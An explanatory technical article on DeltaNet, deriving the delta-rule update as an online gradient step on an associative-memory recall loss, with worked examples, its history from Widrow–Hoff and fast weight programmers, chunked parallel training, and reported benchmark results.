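# The delta rule and DeltaNet as online gradient descent on an associative-memory loss

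## Background: fast weights, linear attention and gradient descent

DeltaNet is a neural network layer that reads sequences such as text. Its memory is a fixed-size matrix, which it updates at every token (a word or a piece of a word). The update follows the delta rule, a method from 1960 for training simple adaptive circuits. It changes the memory in proportion to the difference between what the memory returns and what it should return. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) introduced the layer to fix a weakness of linear attention. Linear attention is a variant of the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, that needs less computation. The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, so one can describe a DeltaNet layer as training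 a small model while it reads.

### Keys, values and a matrix as memory

An attention layer computes three vectors from the representation x_t of each token: a key k_t = W_K x_t, a value v_t = W_V x_t and a query q_t = W_Q x_t. The key is the address to write to, the value is what the layer stores there, and the query is the address to read from. The matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q are slow weights, which are learned in ordinary training and then stay fixed.

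A matrix S with d_v rows and d_k columns can store such pairs. To write a pair, the layer adds the outer product v kᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i k_j. To read, it multiplies the matrix by the query. Why this works is visible from a single stored pair:

(v kᵀ) q = v (kᵀ q)

The result is the stored value v, scaled by the dot product of the key and query. It equals v if the query equals the key and the key has length 1, and it is zero if the query is orthogonal to the key.

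Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give a small example that starts with an all-zero matrix of two rows and three columns. Writing a value v at the key (0, 1, 0)ᵀ adds v to the middle column, and reading with the same key returns v. Writing the same pair again changes the middle column to 2v, so reading now returns the wrong value, even though the first write had stored the correct one.

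### Attention without the softmax

Standard attention keeps all past keys and values in a growing list. At token t it compares the query with every key so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} a_{t,i} v_i, with a_{t,i} = exp(k_iᵀq_t) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(k_jᵀq_t)

The exponential together with the division is the softmax. It makes the weights positive, makes them sum to 1, and gives most of the weight to the best-matching keys. Without it, the weights are bare dot products, and the sum rearranges:

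o_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀ q_t) = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The query has moved out of the sum, which the exponential had prevented. What remains in the brackets is a matrix that depends only on past keys and values, so the layer can build it up token by token. Call it S_t, and start from S_0 = 0:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

This is linear attention as a recurrence. S is its state, and the first line is exactly the outer-product write described above.

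The linear transformer in *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) also passed keys and queries through a function that keeps their entries positive, and divided the output by a normalizer built from a running sum of the keys. Layers in the DeltaNet line usually drop the normalizer. Schlag and colleagues warned that this running sum of positive numbers only grows, which may make the layer unstable.

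The recurrence takes the same amount of computation for every token, whereas softmax attention takes more for each new token as the text grows, so its total computation grows with the square of the length. The recurrence also needs a fixed amount of memory. *FG2-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor of DeltaNet, uses keys and values of 128 numbers each, so the state holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A list of keys and values exceeds that size after 64 tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

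They also reported quality similar to softmax transformers on image generation and speech recognition, but that result has not generalized well. Irie and Gershman write that the plain linear transformer performs far worse than softmax attention in practice. They explain that the softmax allows sharp discrimination among many stored items. Without it, even a growing list of keys and values can do no more than a fixed-size matrix, because the two compute the same output.

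### Interference and the limit of d_k keys

Suppose that the state holds many pairs, all with keys of length 1, and the layer reads with one of the stored keys, k_j. The result is

S k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_iᵀ k_j) v_i

The first term is the correct value. The other terms are interference, because they add every other value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key that the layer is reading. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls this interference the central failure mode that newer variants of linear attention try to fix.

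Interference vanishes only if the keys are orthogonal to one another, and a space of d_k dimensions has at most d_k orthogonal directions. Schlag and colleagues concluded that a linear transformer layer may be over capacity once the sequence is longer than d_k tokens. The noise can grow gradually as pairs are added. If keys of length 1 point in random directions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/d_k, so n other pairs with values of equal length add noise of about √(n/d_k) times the length of the correct value. With 128 dimensions and 128 other pairs, the noise is about as large as the signal.

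This loss comes partly from the size of the matrix and partly from the write rule. With d_k + 1 keys, at least one key is a linear combination of the others, and any matrix must return the same combination of their values for it, whatever the write rule. With d_k or fewer keys, some matrix returns every value exactly as long as the keys are linearly independent, but the plain sum of outer products is usually not that matrix. For example, with the keys (1, 0)ᵀ and (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ, the additive write returns v_1 + 0.6 v_2 for the first key, while the matrix v_1 (1, −0.75) + v_2 (0, 1.25) returns both values exactly. A better write rule can therefore make recall more accurate with a matrix of the same size.

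The additive memory also handles changing facts poorly. If a text places a meeting in one room and later moves it to another, and both statements produce the same key, the memory returns the sum of the two values. *KDA+* (2026) notes that the additive update does not explicitly revise what the memory already holds for a key.

### Gradient descent, one example at a time

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. The gradient collects the partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the weights the other way:

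W ← W − η ∇L(W)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. A batch step computes the gradient over all the examples at the same weights, then updates the weights once. An online step computes the gradient on one example and updates the weights before using the next.

In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) describe Adaline, a machine they built that learned online, one pattern at a time. Its inputs were a 4 × 4 grid of toggle switches, each set to +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each of the sixteen inputs by an adjustable gain, added a seventeenth gain as a constant, and showed the sum on a meter. The operator set a pattern on the grid and the desired output on another switch, then read the error. The operator adjusted all seventeen gains by the same amount, each in whichever direction reduced the error, until the error was zero, and then moved on to the next pattern.

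Widrow and Hoff showed that this routine is steepest descent on the squared error of one pattern. With weights w, input x, desired output d and error e = d − wᵀx, the loss ½e² has the gradient −e x, so the step is w ← w + η e x. After the step, the error is e(1 − η‖x‖²). Seventeen inputs of ±1 give ‖x‖² = 17, so a step size of η = 1/17 removes the error. Correcting only half the error per pattern would halve the step size and double the time the machine takes to adapt.

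The machine stored only the gains, not the past patterns, so it could not protect those patterns from later corrections. If the operator brought back the first pattern after correcting for the second, the error on it would be small but not necessarily zero. This is again interference from overlapping inputs, and it occurs even though each correction was perfect.

### The loss behind the additive write

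The write of linear attention also fits the form of a gradient step. Irie and Gershman list the loss that belongs to it:

L_t(S) = −⟨S k_t, v_t⟩ = −v_tᵀ S k_t

This inner-product loss is low when the vector that the memory returns for k_t points along v_t and is long. Its gradient with respect to S is −v_t k_tᵀ. One online step of size 1 therefore gives S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, the recurrence from above. (*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) has the name "negative correlation loss" for the same quantity.)

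This loss has no minimum. If S = c v kᵀ for some number c, the loss is −c‖v‖²‖k‖², which falls without limit as c grows. The gradient does not depend on S, so it does not vanish once the memory has stored the pair. The hundredth write of a pair is as large as the first, and after n writes at a key of length 1 the memory returns n times the value.

Sun and colleagues therefore call the objective unbounded, since under it the norm of the state can grow without limit while its shape stays the same. Repeated pairs make the norm grow in proportion to their number, unrelated pairs make it grow roughly with the square root of their number, and opposite values at the same key cancel. Nothing in the loss limits this growth. The gradient of a squared error, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the memory comes to return the right value.

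The gradient of the inner-product loss does not depend on the state, so the order of the steps does not matter. Starting from S = 0, online steps through the sequence and a single batch step both produce the matrix Σ v_i k_iᵀ. The squared error has the same gradient at S = 0, which is why some researchers interpret linear attention as one batch step on a squared error.

Calling the additive write gradient descent does not explain very much, because every purely additive rule can be described this way. For any fixed matrix M, adding M to the state S is a gradient step on the loss −⟨S, M⟩, the negative sum of the entrywise products of S and M. The description is more informative when the loss has a minimum and the update depends on how far the state is from it.

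### Fast weight programmers: the inner and the outer loop

In Adaline a person supplied the inputs and desired outputs, whereas in linear attention the slow weights produce both the key and the value. This arrangement goes back to the fast weight programmers of the early 1990s. According to Schlag and colleagues, Christoph von der Malsburg (in 1981) and others had already proposed weights that change quickly with the input, but before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes for another network.

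Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used a slow network that received the input and produced weight changes for a fast network, whose weights served as short-term memory. In one experiment, the slow network received a brief signal indicating which of three parking slots a car was in, mixed with random distracting inputs. Some unknown time later, the fast network had to output the correct slot when its single input unit, "where is my car?", became active. After at most 6,000 time steps of training, the system did this reliably by strengthening the connection from that unit to the correct slot for as long as the car was parked there.

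The slow network could specify the changes in two ways. It could have one output for each fast weight, or one output for each unit at either end of the connections, with each weight changing by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. The second design, the outer product, needs 256 outputs for a 128 × 128 matrix, while the first needs 16,384. Schmidhuber reported results for both designs on only one task, a simple switch, which the outer product took 800 time steps to learn and the first design took 300. The experiments also used a squashing function to keep each fast weight between 0 and 1, so the weights could not grow without bound as they can with the modern additive write. The journal version is Schmidhuber (1992), *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*.

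Three decades later, Schlag and colleagues pointed out that attention without the softmax has this same structure, with W_K, W_V and W_Q forming the slow network and the state S holding the fast weights. Such a layer has an inner loop, which updates S at every token and starts afresh with each sequence, and an outer loop, which is ordinary training. Training updates the slow weights over many sequences, typically to improve next-token prediction, by backpropagating through all the inner loop's writes to S.

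The two loops have different losses. The inner loss measures only how well the memory returns v_t for k_t, and a layer could do that perfectly with useless keys and values. The outer loop makes the stored pairs useful, and it can also reduce interference by spreading the keys apart. Training of this kind can produce in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its input while its slow weights stay fixed.

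DeltaNet keeps this structure but replaces the inner-product loss with a squared error. *OSDN* (2026) describes DeltaNet's update as exactly an online gradient step on a per-token regression loss, and treats this algebra as beyond dispute. It is less clear whether the loss explains why the layer works, in which case minimizing it better should give a better model, or is only a convenient way to write down an update that succeeds for other reasons.

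Researchers have also claimed that some attention layers perform gradient descent even though nobody built a squared error or a correction step into them. They argue that an optimizer emerged from training the slow weights, and the evidence has to come from the trained network's weights and behaviour. This raises the questions of what it means for DeltaNet to perform gradient descent and whether trained attention performs it in the same sense.

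## DeltaNet (2021): one gradient step per token on the recall error

DeltaNet keeps the keys, values, queries and matrix state of linear attention but changes how the layer writes to the state. Before storing a key-value pair, the layer reads the value the state currently returns for the key, then writes only the difference between the new value and that one. Schlag and colleagues motivated this rule by asking how a full memory should revise its contents, and described the result as the delta rule of 1960 with a learned step size. The same update follows from a loss in a few lines of calculus.

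### From the recall error to the update

The recall error of a state S on a pair (k, v) is half the squared distance between what S returns for k and what it should return:

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖² = ½ Σ_i (Σ_j S_ij k_j − v_i)²

The entry S_ij appears only in the i-th term of the outer sum, where k_j multiplies it. The chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂S_ij = (Sk − v)_i k_j

The derivatives for all i and j together form an outer product:

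∇L(S) = (Sk − v) kᵀ

An online step of size β_t from the current state is therefore

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The second line is the delta rule. The layer then reads its output as before, o_t = S_t q_t. The derivation uses no approximation, so each DeltaNet write is exactly one gradient step on the recall error.

Compared with linear attention, the error v_t − S_{t−1}k_t has taken the place of the value v_t.

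*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives linear attention and DeltaNet from the same squared error. In this derivation, linear attention takes one batch gradient step from the zero matrix, whereas DeltaNet takes a step for each key-value pair and evaluates the gradient at the state left by the earlier writes.

### Reading the old value and writing a blend

Schlag and colleagues wrote the update as a sequence of memory operations. The layer first reads the value that the state currently returns for the new key:

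v̄_t = S_{t−1} k_t

It then computes a write strength from the token's representation, using the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

β_t = σ(w_βᵀ x_t)

Next it blends the new value with the old one:

v_new = β_t v_t + (1 − β_t) v̄_t

Finally it removes the old value from the state and writes the blend:

S_t = S_{t−1} − v̄_t k_tᵀ + v_new k_tᵀ

This update is the same as the gradient step above. Its last two terms combine into (v_new − v̄_t) k_tᵀ, and substituting the blend for v_new gives v_new − v̄_t = β_t v_t + (1 − β_t) v̄_t − v̄_t = β_t (v_t − v̄_t). Since v̄_t = S_{t−1}k_t, the update becomes S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ.

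The two formulas agree for keys of any length, but the word "remove" is accurate only for keys of length 1. After the layer subtracts v̄kᵀ, the state returns v̄(1 − ‖k‖²) for the key. That is zero if ‖k‖ = 1, but for a key of length 2 it is −3v̄, so the subtraction triples the value's size and flips its sign.

With keys of length 1, a write strength β of 0 leaves the memory unchanged, and a β of 1 replaces the old value completely. If the state holds v_1 and v_2 at two orthogonal keys of length 1 and a new value v_3 arrives at the second key, the delta rule changes the second value to (1 − β)v_2 + βv_3 and leaves v_1 unchanged. Schlag and colleagues contrasted this with a gated rule that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time, S ← (1 − β)S + βvkᵀ. The gated rule produces the same blend at the second key but also shrinks the unrelated value to (1 − β)v_1.

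### How much of the error one step removes

Let e = v − S_{t−1}k be the error before the write. The error on the same pair after the write is

v − S_t k = e − β e (kᵀk) = (1 − β‖k‖²) e

One step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − β‖k‖², and the recall error by the square of that factor. If the key has length 1 and β = 1, the factor is zero, so the state returns the new value exactly. With the same key and β = 0.25, the step removes a quarter of the error.

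The error shrinks whenever the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which gives the stability condition

0 < β‖k‖² < 2

Each write multiplies the pair's recall error by 1 − β‖k‖². When β‖k‖² is below 1, the step corrects part of the error. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, leaving a smaller error with the opposite sign. Above 2, every repetition makes the error larger. A key of length 2 with β = 1 gives a factor of −3, so ten writes of the same pair would multiply the error by 59,049.

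The sigmoid keeps β below 1, but stability also depends on the length of the key. In their language models, Schlag and colleagues passed the keys through ELU + 1, a function that makes every entry positive and turns an entry of 0 into 1. A key of 32 zeros becomes 32 ones, with ‖k‖² = 32, and even β = 0.1 gives a factor of 1 − β‖k‖² = −2.2. Schlag and colleagues reported that their delta-rule language models diverged unless they normalized the keys and queries.

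They fixed this by dividing each vector by the sum of its entries. They derived this normalization from the requirement that the weights on the written value and on the removed values balance. It also keeps the update stable, because a vector of positive entries that sum to 1 has a squared length of at most 1. But the squared length can be as low as 1/d_k. For a key spread evenly over 32 entries, a full-strength write removes only about 3% of the error.

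Dividing each key by its length ‖k‖ instead makes β‖k‖² equal to β, so the write strength alone determines how much of the error is removed. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) uses this normalization in its DeltaNet layer, where it performed better in the paper's experiments. With β = 1, the layer's transition matrix I − kkᵀ is a projection that erases the state's component along the key and preserves the other d_k − 1 directions. Later versions of the layer also allow β between 1 and 2.

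One can also normalize the step and leave the key alone. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, divide a learned number between 0 and 1 by ‖k‖² (plus a small constant) to obtain β. They tested the change in Gated DeltaNet, a successor that also shrinks the old state at each token. With 0.4 billion parameters and a short training run of 1 billion tokens, perplexity on held-out text fell from 8.50 to 8.09. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.)

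Without the small constant, the two remedies differ only in the scale of the stored value. If the key is k = r u, where u has length 1, dividing the step by ‖k‖² gives S + β(v/r − Su)uᵀ. This is the delta rule for the normalized key u, with the value v divided by the key's length r.

### Least mean squares inside a layer

Outside language modeling, this algorithm is known as least mean squares (LMS). Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call it the most popular method for adapting weights in signal processing. Its commercial uses included high-speed modems and echo cancellers for long-distance telephone lines. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) identifies the stability range, from 0 to 2, as the classical step-size condition for LMS.

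In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe LMS as an online form of linear regression. An online method suits a layer with a fixed-size memory because such a layer cannot keep the earlier pairs.

Each row of DeltaNet's state corresponds to one Adaline, the machine that Widrow and Hoff adjusted by hand. The key supplies the inputs to every row, and each row's desired output is one entry of the value. All rows use the same step size. Widrow and Hoff's step of 1/17 corresponds to β = 1 for a key of unit length.

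DeltaNet uses the same update rule as LMS, but its inputs, desired outputs and step size all come from slow weights and change with every token. It also processes each pair of input and desired output only once. Widrow and Lehr state the goal of LMS as minimizing the sum of squared errors over the training set, but taking one large step per pair does not generally minimize that sum. Wang and colleagues note that the online steps favor recent pairs.

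Zou and colleagues show that a step with β‖k‖² = 1 moves the state to the nearest matrix that returns v for the key k, measured by the sum of squared changes to the entries. The step therefore projects the state onto the set of matrices that satisfy Sk = v. Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving systems of linear equations this way in 1937, projecting onto one equation at a time and cycling through them repeatedly.

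Widrow and Lehr describe a similar idea, the "minimal disturbance principle", which advises adding new information while disturbing stored information as little as possible. DeltaNet follows this principle only in a limited sense, because the projection minimizes the change to the matrix entries regardless of which other keys hold values that the layer may need later.

### Three writes worked by hand

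A small example shows which recall errors the delta rule corrects and which remain. The values are single numbers, so the state is a row of two numbers. The two keys, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. Using a write strength of 1 throughout, the layer stores 4 at a, then 5 at b, then 1 at a. The last write revises the first, so the memory should end up returning 1 for a and 5 for b.

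| Write | Linear attention: S | Reads a | Reads b | Delta rule: S | Reads a | Reads b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at a | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 at b | (7, 4) | 7 | 7.4 | (5.56, 2.08) | 5.56 | 5 |
| 1 at a | (8, 4) | 8 | 8 | (1, 2.08) | 1 | 2.264 |

Linear attention adds 4a, 5b and 1a to get (8, 4). For a it returns 4 + 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 8, which is the sum of the outdated value, the current value and interference from b. For b it returns 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 8. Both readings are wrong, and they are equal only by coincidence.

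This result also shows that calling linear attention a gradient step on the squared error can mean little. Over the three pairs, the summed recall error is ½(16 + 25 + 1) = 21 at the zero matrix and ½(16 + 9 + 49) = 37 at (8, 4). The batch step follows the direction of steepest descent, but a step of size 1 overshoots and ends at a higher loss.

The delta rule makes the same first write. Before the second, it reads 2.4 for b, left over from the write for a, so it writes only the missing 2.6. This adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) to the state, and b now returns 5. But the write also raises the reading for a from 4 to 5.56. When a returns with the value 1, the error is 1 − 5.56 = −4.56, and the correction brings the state to (1, 2.08). The reading for a is now 1, and the outdated 4 no longer affects it.

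That last correction damages b. A write at key k changes the reading at any other key k′ by

β (v − Sk)(kᵀk′)

Here the change is −4.56 × 0.6 = −2.736, which takes b from 5 to 2.264. The delta rule removes interference at the key it is writing to, but every write can still create interference at other keys. The size of this disturbance depends on the error, whereas in linear attention it depends on the whole value, so the disturbance is small when the new pair agrees with what the memory already returns. The error is large in this example because the value at a has changed.

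Most of the damage falls on older pairs. If both writes at a came before the write at b, the state would end at (3.64, 3.52), which gives a reading of exactly 5 for b but 3.64 instead of 1 for a. A smaller write strength would reduce the damage to b but leave the correction at a incomplete. With β = 0.5 for the final write in the original order, the layer would return 3.632 for b and 3.28 for a.

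The state can store both current values, since the matrix (1, 5.5) returns 1 for a and 5 for b. Kaczmarz's method would approach this matrix by repeatedly writing 5 at b and then 1 at a. Each round would multiply the error at b by 0.6² = 0.36, reducing it from 2.736 to 0.985 and then to 0.355. DeltaNet cannot do this unless the text repeats the pairs, because it no longer has the pair for b when the new value for a arrives.

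Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, measured this kind of disturbance in trained language models with 340 million parameters. One used Kimi Delta Attention, a successor of DeltaNet that also decays the state. For selected pairs, they compared the recall error just before and just after the next token's write, to exclude the effect of the decay. In the ninth of the model's 18 layers, the next write reduced the error on the earlier pair in 51.2% of cases, and the median change was close to zero. In the last layer, it reduced the error in only 30.5% of cases. Later writes therefore often disturb earlier pairs in trained models too.

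### The experiments of 2021

Schlag and colleagues first tested the capacity limit of linear attention without the delta rule. Each sequence contained different keys, each with its own value, and ended with one of the keys as a query. The model had to return the matching value, and since the query came last, it had to store every pair. Keys had 64 dimensions, and the number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. For each number, Schlag and colleagues trained a new model until its loss fell below 0.001 or stopped improving.

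Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, close to its limit of 64 orthogonal keys. Randomly chosen keys would have interfered much earlier, so the slow weights had evidently learned to spread the keys apart. Three variants with keys expanded to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions also began to fail near their own limits. Softmax attention, which keeps the full list of pairs, did best, although it was hard to train to full convergence with more than 500 keys.

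In a second test, Schlag and colleagues compared write rules on sequences of 40 pairs drawn at random from 20 keys and 20 values, so many keys received a new value partway through. The correct answer was always the most recent value. The expanded keys had 128 dimensions, so capacity was sufficient, but the additive rule still failed because, as in the worked example, it cannot remove an outdated value. The delta rule learned the task better than the additive rule and two versions of an earlier update rule from the same group, and it remained better as the number of keys grew to 200.

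The third test was language modeling on WikiText-103, about 28,000 Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. The small models had about 40 million parameters and processed 256 words at a time, and the medium ones had about 90 million and processed 384. Both had 16 layers with eight heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism with separate memories. Each memory had only 16 or 32 key dimensions, so it could hold far fewer orthogonal keys than there were words in the text processed at one time. The comparison also included the Performer, a form of linear attention that approximates the softmax with random features. The results are given as perplexity on the test articles. A perplexity of 35 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely words.

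| Model | Write rule | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer | additive | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear transformer | delta (DeltaNet) | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Performer | additive | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Performer | delta | 37.2 | 31.8 |
| Softmax transformer | none | 34.1 | 29.6 |

The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap between the linear and the softmax transformer in the small models and somewhat less than half in the medium models. It slowed training slightly, from 66,000 to 63,000 words per second. The code processed tokens one after another, and a parallel method followed in 2024.

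It is unclear from these numbers why the rule helps. The delta models subtract the old value, but they also have a learned write strength, which the additive models lack. Part of the gain could come from writing less at unimportant tokens.

Schlag and colleagues also tried to test whether the delta rule's gain depends on an overfull memory. They expanded the keys of the small linear transformer to 256 dimensions in total, which they considered enough for a segment of 256 words. The additive rule did not benefit, with a perplexity of 38.8, while the delta rule reached 35.0. They suggested that language modeling may depend less on exact retrieval than the synthetic tasks do. However, the 256 dimensions were split among eight separate memories of 32 each, so each memory was still too small for the segment. The experiment therefore shows only that doubling the capacity did not substitute for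 a better write rule.

The largest difference appeared when Schlag and colleagues carried the memory over from one segment to the next instead of resetting it, while still backpropagating only within each segment. The medium linear transformer with the additive rule, which keeps accumulating values as it reads, broke down, with a test perplexity above 260. DeltaNet, which revises stored values to correct errors, reached 29.4, better than any of their DeltaNet models with limited context.

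DeltaNet also did well for the size of its memory in this setting. Transformer-XL, a softmax model that carries over a list of past representations, had a perplexity of 65.5 with a memory as small as DeltaNet's. With eight times as much memory it reached 30.1, still slightly worse than DeltaNet. Storing a long past exactly still worked better when there was enough memory for it, and Transformer-XL reached 27.4 with 16 times DeltaNet's memory and 25.5 with 48 times.

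Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the additive rule in later work on language modeling, reinforcement learning, time series classification and image generation.

### What the slow weights learn to optimize

In all of these language models, training minimized the error in predicting the next word. The slow weights that produce the keys, the values and β learn only from this error, not from the recall error. The layer's ordinary computation includes the gradient of the recall error but not the error itself.

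The synthetic retrieval tests come closer to training on recall, because their training loss was the squared distance between the retrieved value and the correct one. But that loss was computed for a single query at the end of the sequence, after all the writes, while each inner step uses the recall error for only the pair the layer is currently writing.

The two objectives can favor different write strengths. For a key of length 1, the recall error on the current pair is always lowest at β = 1, so if only that error mattered, the layer would have no reason to learn β. A smaller value makes sense only because older contents may still be useful, as in the example where β = 0.5 protected the value at b. The inner loss doesn't measure whether they are, so the slow weights must learn this from the prediction error.

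The recall error also leaves out the query, since it measures what the state returns for the key. But the output depends on what the state returns for the query, so low recall error helps prediction only if the slow weights produce useful values and queries that resemble the right keys.

Irie and Gershman connect this arrangement to "mesa-optimization", a term for a trained model that optimizes some objective internally. Researchers often have to infer that objective from the model's behaviour or weights. In DeltaNet, the designers built the inner objective into the update equation, and training determines only what the layer uses it for.

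## DeltaNet as a linear recurrence (2024): parallel training and state tracking

Each DeltaNet write depends on the state left by the previous one, so the 2021 code was slow on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast only when they can do many operations at once. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* describes a method that computes many writes together without changing their results, and applies it to models with up to 3 billion parameters. The method first rewrites the delta rule as a linear recurrence. Other researchers then used the same form to show that DeltaNet can track a changing situation, such as the order of cups as someone swaps them, if it takes larger steps than recall requires.

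### What happens to the old contents

Collecting the terms of the delta rule that contain the old state gives

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The matrix in brackets is the transition matrix. It determines what remains of the old contents, and the second term adds the new value. For any vector x orthogonal to k, (I − βkkᵀ)x = x, so the matrix has the eigenvalue 1 in d_k − 1 directions and leaves the contents there alone. For the key itself,

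(I − βkkᵀ)k = (1 − β‖k‖²)k

so the last eigenvalue is 1 − β‖k‖². (The 2024 paper prints the norm without the square, which makes no difference for its keys of length 1.) This is the same factor by which a write multiplies the error on its own pair. Here it gives the share of the old value at k that survives the write.

In the earlier worked example, the state was (4, 0) when the layer wrote 5 at b = (0.6, 0.8) with a write strength of 1. The transition matrix for b has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It turns (4, 0) into (2.56, −1.92), which returns 0 for b. Adding 5b = (3, 4) then gives (5.56, 2.08), the same state as before.

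Mamba and gated linear attention (GLA), two competing layers, have diagonal transition matrices, which can only rescale each entry of the state separately. DeltaNet's matrix can move contents between columns as well. An arbitrary matrix could also do this, but would take on the order of d_v d_k² operations per token to apply. DeltaNet needs only about d_v d_k, because a single key determines its matrix.

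The transition matrix depends on the current token but not on the state, so the recurrence is linear in the state. This linearity makes parallel training possible.

### Pseudo-values

Linear attention is easy to compute in parallel because the vector it writes, v_t, does not depend on the state. DeltaNet instead writes a correction, which the 2024 paper calls a pseudo-value:

u_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)

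S_t = S_{t−1} + u_t k_tᵀ = Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_iᵀ

DeltaNet is therefore linear attention over corrected values. Once the pseudo-values are known, everything else can proceed as in linear attention. Replacing S_{t−1} in the first line by the sum in the second gives a formula that contains only vectors and their dot products:

u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t))

The layer can compute its corrections without building the state matrix. Doing this over a whole text would still be slow because each pseudo-value depends on all earlier ones and the number of dot products grows with the square of the text's length. The method therefore divides the text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, and uses the formula only within each chunk.

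### Solving for a whole chunk

Let S_0 be the state at the start of a chunk and number the chunk's tokens from 1 to C. Each pseudo-value then splits into a part that ignores S_0 and a part that accounts for it:

u_r = û_r − S_0 w_r

û_r = β_r (v_r − Σ_{i<r} û_i (k_iᵀk_r))

w_r = β_r (k_r − Σ_{i<r} w_i (k_iᵀk_r))

Here û_r is the pseudo-value that the layer would compute if the chunk started from an empty state, and S_0 w_r corrects for what the state already held. The vectors w_r also give the product of all the chunk's transition matrices in a compact form:

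(I − β_1k_1k_1ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_Ck_Ck_Cᵀ) = I − Σ_i w_i k_iᵀ

Numerical analysts have used this form since the 1980s for products of Householder matrices, the reflections I − 2kkᵀ where the key k has length 1. With the form, the GPU can store one extra vector per token instead of a full matrix.

The formulas for û and w still run token by token, but both are systems of linear equations. Let the rows of K and V be the chunk's keys and values, let B be the diagonal matrix of write strengths, and let L be the part of BKKᵀ below the diagonal. Then

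(I + L) Û = BV

(I + L) W = BK

All entries of I + L above the diagonal are zero, so one can solve each system from the top row down. For the three writes of the worked example, which stored 4 at a, 5 at b and 1 at a in an empty state, the first system is

u_1 = 4

0.6 u_1 + u_2 = 5

u_1 + 0.6 u_2 + u_3 = 1

The solution is 4, 2.6 and −4.56, exactly the errors that the layer corrected when it made the writes one at a time.

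L depends on the keys and write strengths but not on the state, so the GPU can solve these small systems for all chunks at the same time. It then goes through the chunks in order. For each one it computes the pseudo-values U = Û − W S_0ᵀ and advances the state by the whole chunk in one matrix product:

S_next = S_0 + UᵀK

The model computes the outputs from S_0, the pseudo-values and the dot products between keys and queries, as in linear attention. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens needs 32 sequential state updates instead of 2,048.

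Apart from rounding, the layer takes the same gradient steps as the sequential code, each from the state that the previous step produced. This is because every pseudo-value includes the effect of all earlier tokens' writes, even those in the same chunk. Without the matrix L, which accounts for the order of the writes, the layer would measure every error against the state at the start of the chunk, which would amount to a batch step. Some later layer designs do compute their updates from such a stale state, but in DeltaNet this would match the sequential result only if the keys within a chunk were orthogonal.

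### The models of 2024

With this method, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet trained almost as fast as GLA and much faster than Mamba. Switching to keys and queries of length 1 by itself lowered Wikitext perplexity from 31.12 to 28.03 in a 340-million-parameter model. The layer also gained a short convolution, which mixes each key, value and query with those of the three preceding tokens.

On MAD, a set of six synthetic tasks, DeltaNet scored 100% on in-context recall, recall with noise, and selective copying. On in-context recall, GLA reached 80.8% and a transformer 94.1%. DeltaNet's weakest result relative to other models was 52.8% on the Memorize task, compared with 85.2% for the transformer and 89.5% for Mamba. The associations in that task stay the same across sequences, so a model has to store them in its slow weights, and a better rule for writing to the state offers no obvious advantage.

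The larger language models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikitext and accuracy on three tasks that require finding information in a given text: SWDE (web pages), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and FDA (PDF documents). State size is expressed relative to the number of layers times the model's width.

| Model | Wikitext perplexity | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA | State size |
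|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 66.6 | 31.5 | 27.4 | grows with text |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 41.4 | 35.2 | 6.2 | 64 |
| GLA with convolution | 17.25 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 256 |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 49.5 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 128 |
| DeltaNet with two attention layers | 16.55 | 71.0 | 43.0 | 29.8 | grows with text |

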